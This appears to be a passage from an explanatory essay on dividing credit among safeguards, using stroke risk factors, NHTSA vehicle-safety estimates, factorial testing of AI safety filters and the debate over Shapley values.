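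Ferguson and colleagues applied the method to ten risk factors for stroke, using data from 32 countries. Ten factors can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, so the researchers sampled 10,000 orders. The average fractions summed to 88.6%, with high blood pressure contributing 23.0% and physical inactivity 19.5%. Inactivity would have received only 16.5% if they had ignored its effects on other factors, such as blood pressure. Safeguards can also affect each other. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, leaves fewer harmful answers for a filter to catch.

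The stroke results depend on assumptions about which factors influence which, and on there being no important hidden causes. Levine raises a more basic objection, that an attributable fraction has little practical meaning unless someone can specify an intervention that would remove the risk and change nothing else. A software filter can meet that condition because engineers can switch it off, but a company's "safety culture" probably can't.

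Broad definitions also inflate credit. Levine points out that if being over 15 counted as a risk factor for breast cancer, its attributable fraction could be 100%. Similarly, a company that claims credit for its whole "safety programme" can count almost anything that reduces harm as part of it.

### Counting the lives saved by car safety technologies

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has used a sequential method to divide credit among seat belts, air bags and other technologies. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) estimates each technology's effect by comparing vehicles that have it with vehicles built just before its introduction. Those earlier vehicles already had the previous technologies, so each estimate measures what the new one added.

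Kahane's conference paper on the same study explains the calculation with a simplified example. Suppose 381 drivers die in head-on crashes in cars that have air bags, seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns. Air bags cut deaths among belted drivers by 25.3%, so without them there would have been 381 ÷ 0.747 = 510 deaths. Removing seat belts as well raises the number to 879, and replacing the steering columns with rigid ones raises it to 1,000. The three technologies together therefore saved 619 lives.

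Kahane removes the newest technology first. A different order would give the same total but could divide it differently among the technologies. The table below shows how much the order could matter, assuming that each technology prevents the same percentage of deaths regardless of which others are present.

| Lives saved | Kahane's order | Opposite order | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering columns | 121 | 52 | 85 |
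| Seat belts | 369 | 314 | 346 |
| Air bags | 129 | 253 | 189 |

Each column sums to 619, apart from rounding. Kahane's order gives the oldest technology its first-in credit and the newest its last-in credit. This order is useful for describing what each technology added when it arrived, but it isn't a neutral way to compare them.

The choice also affects the real figures. Kahane credits seat belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012, whereas NHTSA's official estimate is 12,174. The official figure is how many more people would have died if nobody had worn a belt and the vehicles had otherwise stayed the same, so it is a last-in credit. Kahane's is higher because it also removes newer technologies, such as electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skidding. Without them there would be more serious crashes, so seat belts would save more people.

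The study's total also accounts for a moving baseline. Deaths among occupants of cars and light trucks fell from 28,183 in 1960 to 21,696 in 2012, a drop of about 6,500. Kahane estimates that without the technologies, deaths would have risen to 49,214 as people drove more. The technologies therefore saved about 27,500 occupants in 2012, more than four times the figure from a before-after comparison.

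In the same report, the death rate per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction to vehicle technology and a 57% reduction to everything else, including better roads, medical care and changes in who drives. These reductions multiply, so their percentages can sum to more than 100%, in this case 113%. Vehicle technology left 44% of the risk and everything else left 43% of that, or about 19% of the original rate. The Shapley values would be about 40 percentage points for vehicle technology and 41 for the rest.

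Kahane estimates that the technologies saved 613,501 lives in total from 1960 to 2012. A later update, NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, puts the figure at more than 860,000 for 1968 to 2019. These estimates assume that people would have driven just as much, and in the same way, without the technologies. Kahane acknowledges that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people. The technologies' true effect could therefore be smaller than estimated.

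### Testing safeguards in combination

NHTSA had to estimate what would have happened without each technology, but an AI company can often switch its safeguards off in private tests. A factorial test extends the single-safeguard experiment by trying every combination of safeguards. Testing two filters requires four versions of the system: one with neither filter, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both.

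Anthropic's test of its prototype filters added protections in a fixed order, and the results show why the other combinations matter. The answer filter came last and cut the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 0.5%, so it gets credit for only 1.5 percentage points. Before the prompt filter was added, the rate was about 14%. If the answer filter had been added then and still stopped three-quarters of harmful answers, it would have gotten credit for 10.5 points.

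The number of combinations doubles with every added safeguard. Measuring one combination's success rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to about 1,070 attempts. Testing every combination of two safeguards therefore takes up to about 4,300 attempts, and testing all 1,024 combinations of ten safeguards takes up to about 1.1 million.

A company can avoid most of this work if the safeguards are filters that only read text. It can run all the filters on the same attempts, without blocking anything, and record which attempts each filter would have blocked. From those records it can calculate the effect of every combination of filters. This method does not work for safety training, which changes the model's answers, or for safeguards that change what a user does next.

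Estimating how much safeguard B changes safeguard A's effect takes about four times as many attempts as estimating A's average effect with the same precision, if the attempts are split equally among neither safeguard, A alone, B alone and both. Even if two filters fail independently, B stops fewer additional attempts when A is present, because fewer are left to stop. It is therefore better to compare the number that get through both filters with the number that independence predicts. In the example, 150 got through, 2.5 times the predicted 60.

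Very good filters need much larger tests. If two filters each miss 1% of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 should get through both. If a company makes 1,000 attempts and none gets through, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the expected rate. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts with none getting through. This calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If they are 30,000 variations on twenty methods, the test may provide little evidence about how well the filters block other methods.

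With many safeguards, a company can test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. Five safeguards have 32 combinations, but a standard design that tests 16 of them can measure each safeguard's effect and every interaction between two safeguards. The design assumes that interactions among three or more are negligible, which may be false if one attack can beat several safeguards.

For ten safeguards, a simpler plan is to test the system with none, with each one alone, with each one removed in turn, and with all ten. These 22 versions give the total effect and each safeguard's first-in and last-in credit. If the safeguards only duplicate each other's effects, each one's Shapley value must lie between its first-in and last-in credits, and that range may be precise enough.

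If not, the company can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, as Ferguson and colleagues did. They had previously suggested sampling at least 1,000 orders for reasonable accuracy. With 20 safeguards, that would mean testing at most about 19,000 of more than a million combinations. With ten safeguards, sampling that many orders would save little because there are only 1,024 combinations.

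### The dispute over Shapley values

The researcher Nuño Sempere argues in *Shapley values* that people who work together should divide credit using Shapley values instead of each claiming the whole difference they made. In one example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If they fund the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, because it needed both donations. If both choose the option that gives them the most credit, they produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values would be 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, which favors the separate projects.

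Individual claims of credit can also be too small. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, so neither made a difference if the other would have invented it anyway. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. He imagines that ten people each reproduce and release the language model GPT-2, when one release would have done all the damage. Each could say that their release made no difference, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the damage.

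Sempere's case also rests on the mathematical result that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a total while satisfying four simple conditions. The shares must sum to the total, interchangeable contributors must receive equal shares, and someone who never makes a difference must receive nothing. If a group produces two separate benefits, each member's share of the combined benefit must equal the sum of their shares of the two.

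These conditions do not determine who or what counts as one contributor. Suppose the company that makes filter A installs an identical copy and lists it as a separate safeguard. If A and B miss attempts independently, the two copies together still stop 800 attempts without B and 940 with it. But their combined Shapley value is 613, up from 520 for A alone, and B's falls from 420 to 327. If the company instead splits A into two parts that are useless without each other, their combined value is only 427. Anyone who uses Shapley values to reward suppliers should therefore agree on the list of safeguards before calculating the values.

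The main objection to dividing credit is that decisions should depend on what each option would change. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends this view with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Four people can save 100 lives together, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save 50 people alone. An equal share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so someone who divides the credit equally would leave to save the 50. But if the other three are going anyway, leaving would save 50 people and let 100 die.

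A company could make the same mistake with its safeguards. In the example with coinciding misses, filter B has a Shapley value of 375 but stops only 50 attempts that A misses. If the company could use B's budget to stop 100 other attempts, it should replace B. The monitor that flags accounts has a Shapley value of only 300, but without it 600 more attempts would succeed. Replacing it with a safeguard that stopped 400 other attempts would look like an improvement by Shapley value, but 200 more attempts would succeed.

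*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* replies that other people's decisions are often still open. Its example is three teams developing vaccines, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. If success is worth three times the cost of one team, each could conclude that it would return only 37.5 cents per dollar and give up, even though one team working alone would return $1.50 per dollar.

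The 12.5% figure applies only if the other two teams will go ahead, so a team that expects them to drop out should use a higher one. Shapley values also don't reliably lead to the right number of teams. In an example from the comments on that post, success is worth 8 and each team costs 2. One or two teams give an expected net benefit of 2, but a third reduces it to 1. With three teams, each one's Shapley value after costs is one-third, so all three would go ahead if teams joined whenever their share was positive. They would do better to compare the total net benefit of one, two and three teams, then agree on who should go ahead.

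A commenter on the 2026 post points out that sharing credit and choosing what to do are different tasks, and this distinction resolves much of the dispute. Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide recognition or payment once the total is known, but they are a poor guide to which safeguards to keep.

Côté and Steuwer accept that Shapley values work in principle, but argue that they require far more information than anyone has about international aid. Three interventions have eight possible combinations, and in the real world we can observe the result of only one. A company can test the other seven if the interventions are filters. A regulator cannot test every combination of a new law, company policies and press attention, and may be able to estimate only their combined effect, as in the study of deepfake forums. Publishing that total is better than dividing it with invented numbers.

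### When a later safeguard makes an earlier one redundant

A safeguard's credit can change even if the safeguard does not. Suppose a company runs only filter A in the first year and stops 800 of 1,000 attempts. In the second year, the number of attempts doubles, and the company adds filter C, which stops 95% of them, including everything A would catch.

| Attempts stopped | Year 1, A only | Year 2, A | Year 2, C |
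|---|---|---|---|
| First-in credit | 800 | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Last-in credit | 800 | 0 | 300 |
| Shapley value | 800 | 800 | 1,100 |
| Credit in order of introduction | 800 | 1,600 | 300 |

A's Shapley value is the same in both years. If we credit the filters in the order they were introduced, as Kahane did with car technologies, A's credit doubles in the second year. But removing A in the second year would let no more attempts through. Both methods still credit A with attempts that C would now stop, and the growth in attempts hides that A has become redundant.

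The company should still credit A with stopping 800 attempts in the first year. How much credit A deserves in the second year depends on why the company added C. If it would have added C anyway, A made no difference that year. If engineers could build C only because A had collected examples of attacks, then without A the company would have had neither, and all 1,900 attempts would have succeeded. Switching A off today can therefore have no effect even when having built it had a large one.

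A may also be worth keeping as a backup. If C is down 5% of the time, about 100 attempts will arrive then, and A will stop 80 of them. A's last-in credit is then 80, which the company can compare with the cost of running A and the harmless requests it refuses.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | What to calculate |
|---|---|
| What would happen if we removed this safeguard and kept the rest? | Last-in credit |
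| What would this safeguard do by itself? | First-in credit |
| How much harm do all our safeguards prevent? | Total effect of the whole set |
| Which safeguards should we run? | Total effect of each possible set, minus its costs |
| How should we share credit or payment for the result? | Shapley value |

A safeguard's last-in credit measures the effect of removing it while the others stay in place. When filters A and B often miss the same attempts, their last-in credits are 150 and 50, but removing both would let through 850 more attempts, not the 200 that the credits add up to. A company that wants to retire several safeguards should repeat the test after each removal, or test the system with all of them switched off.
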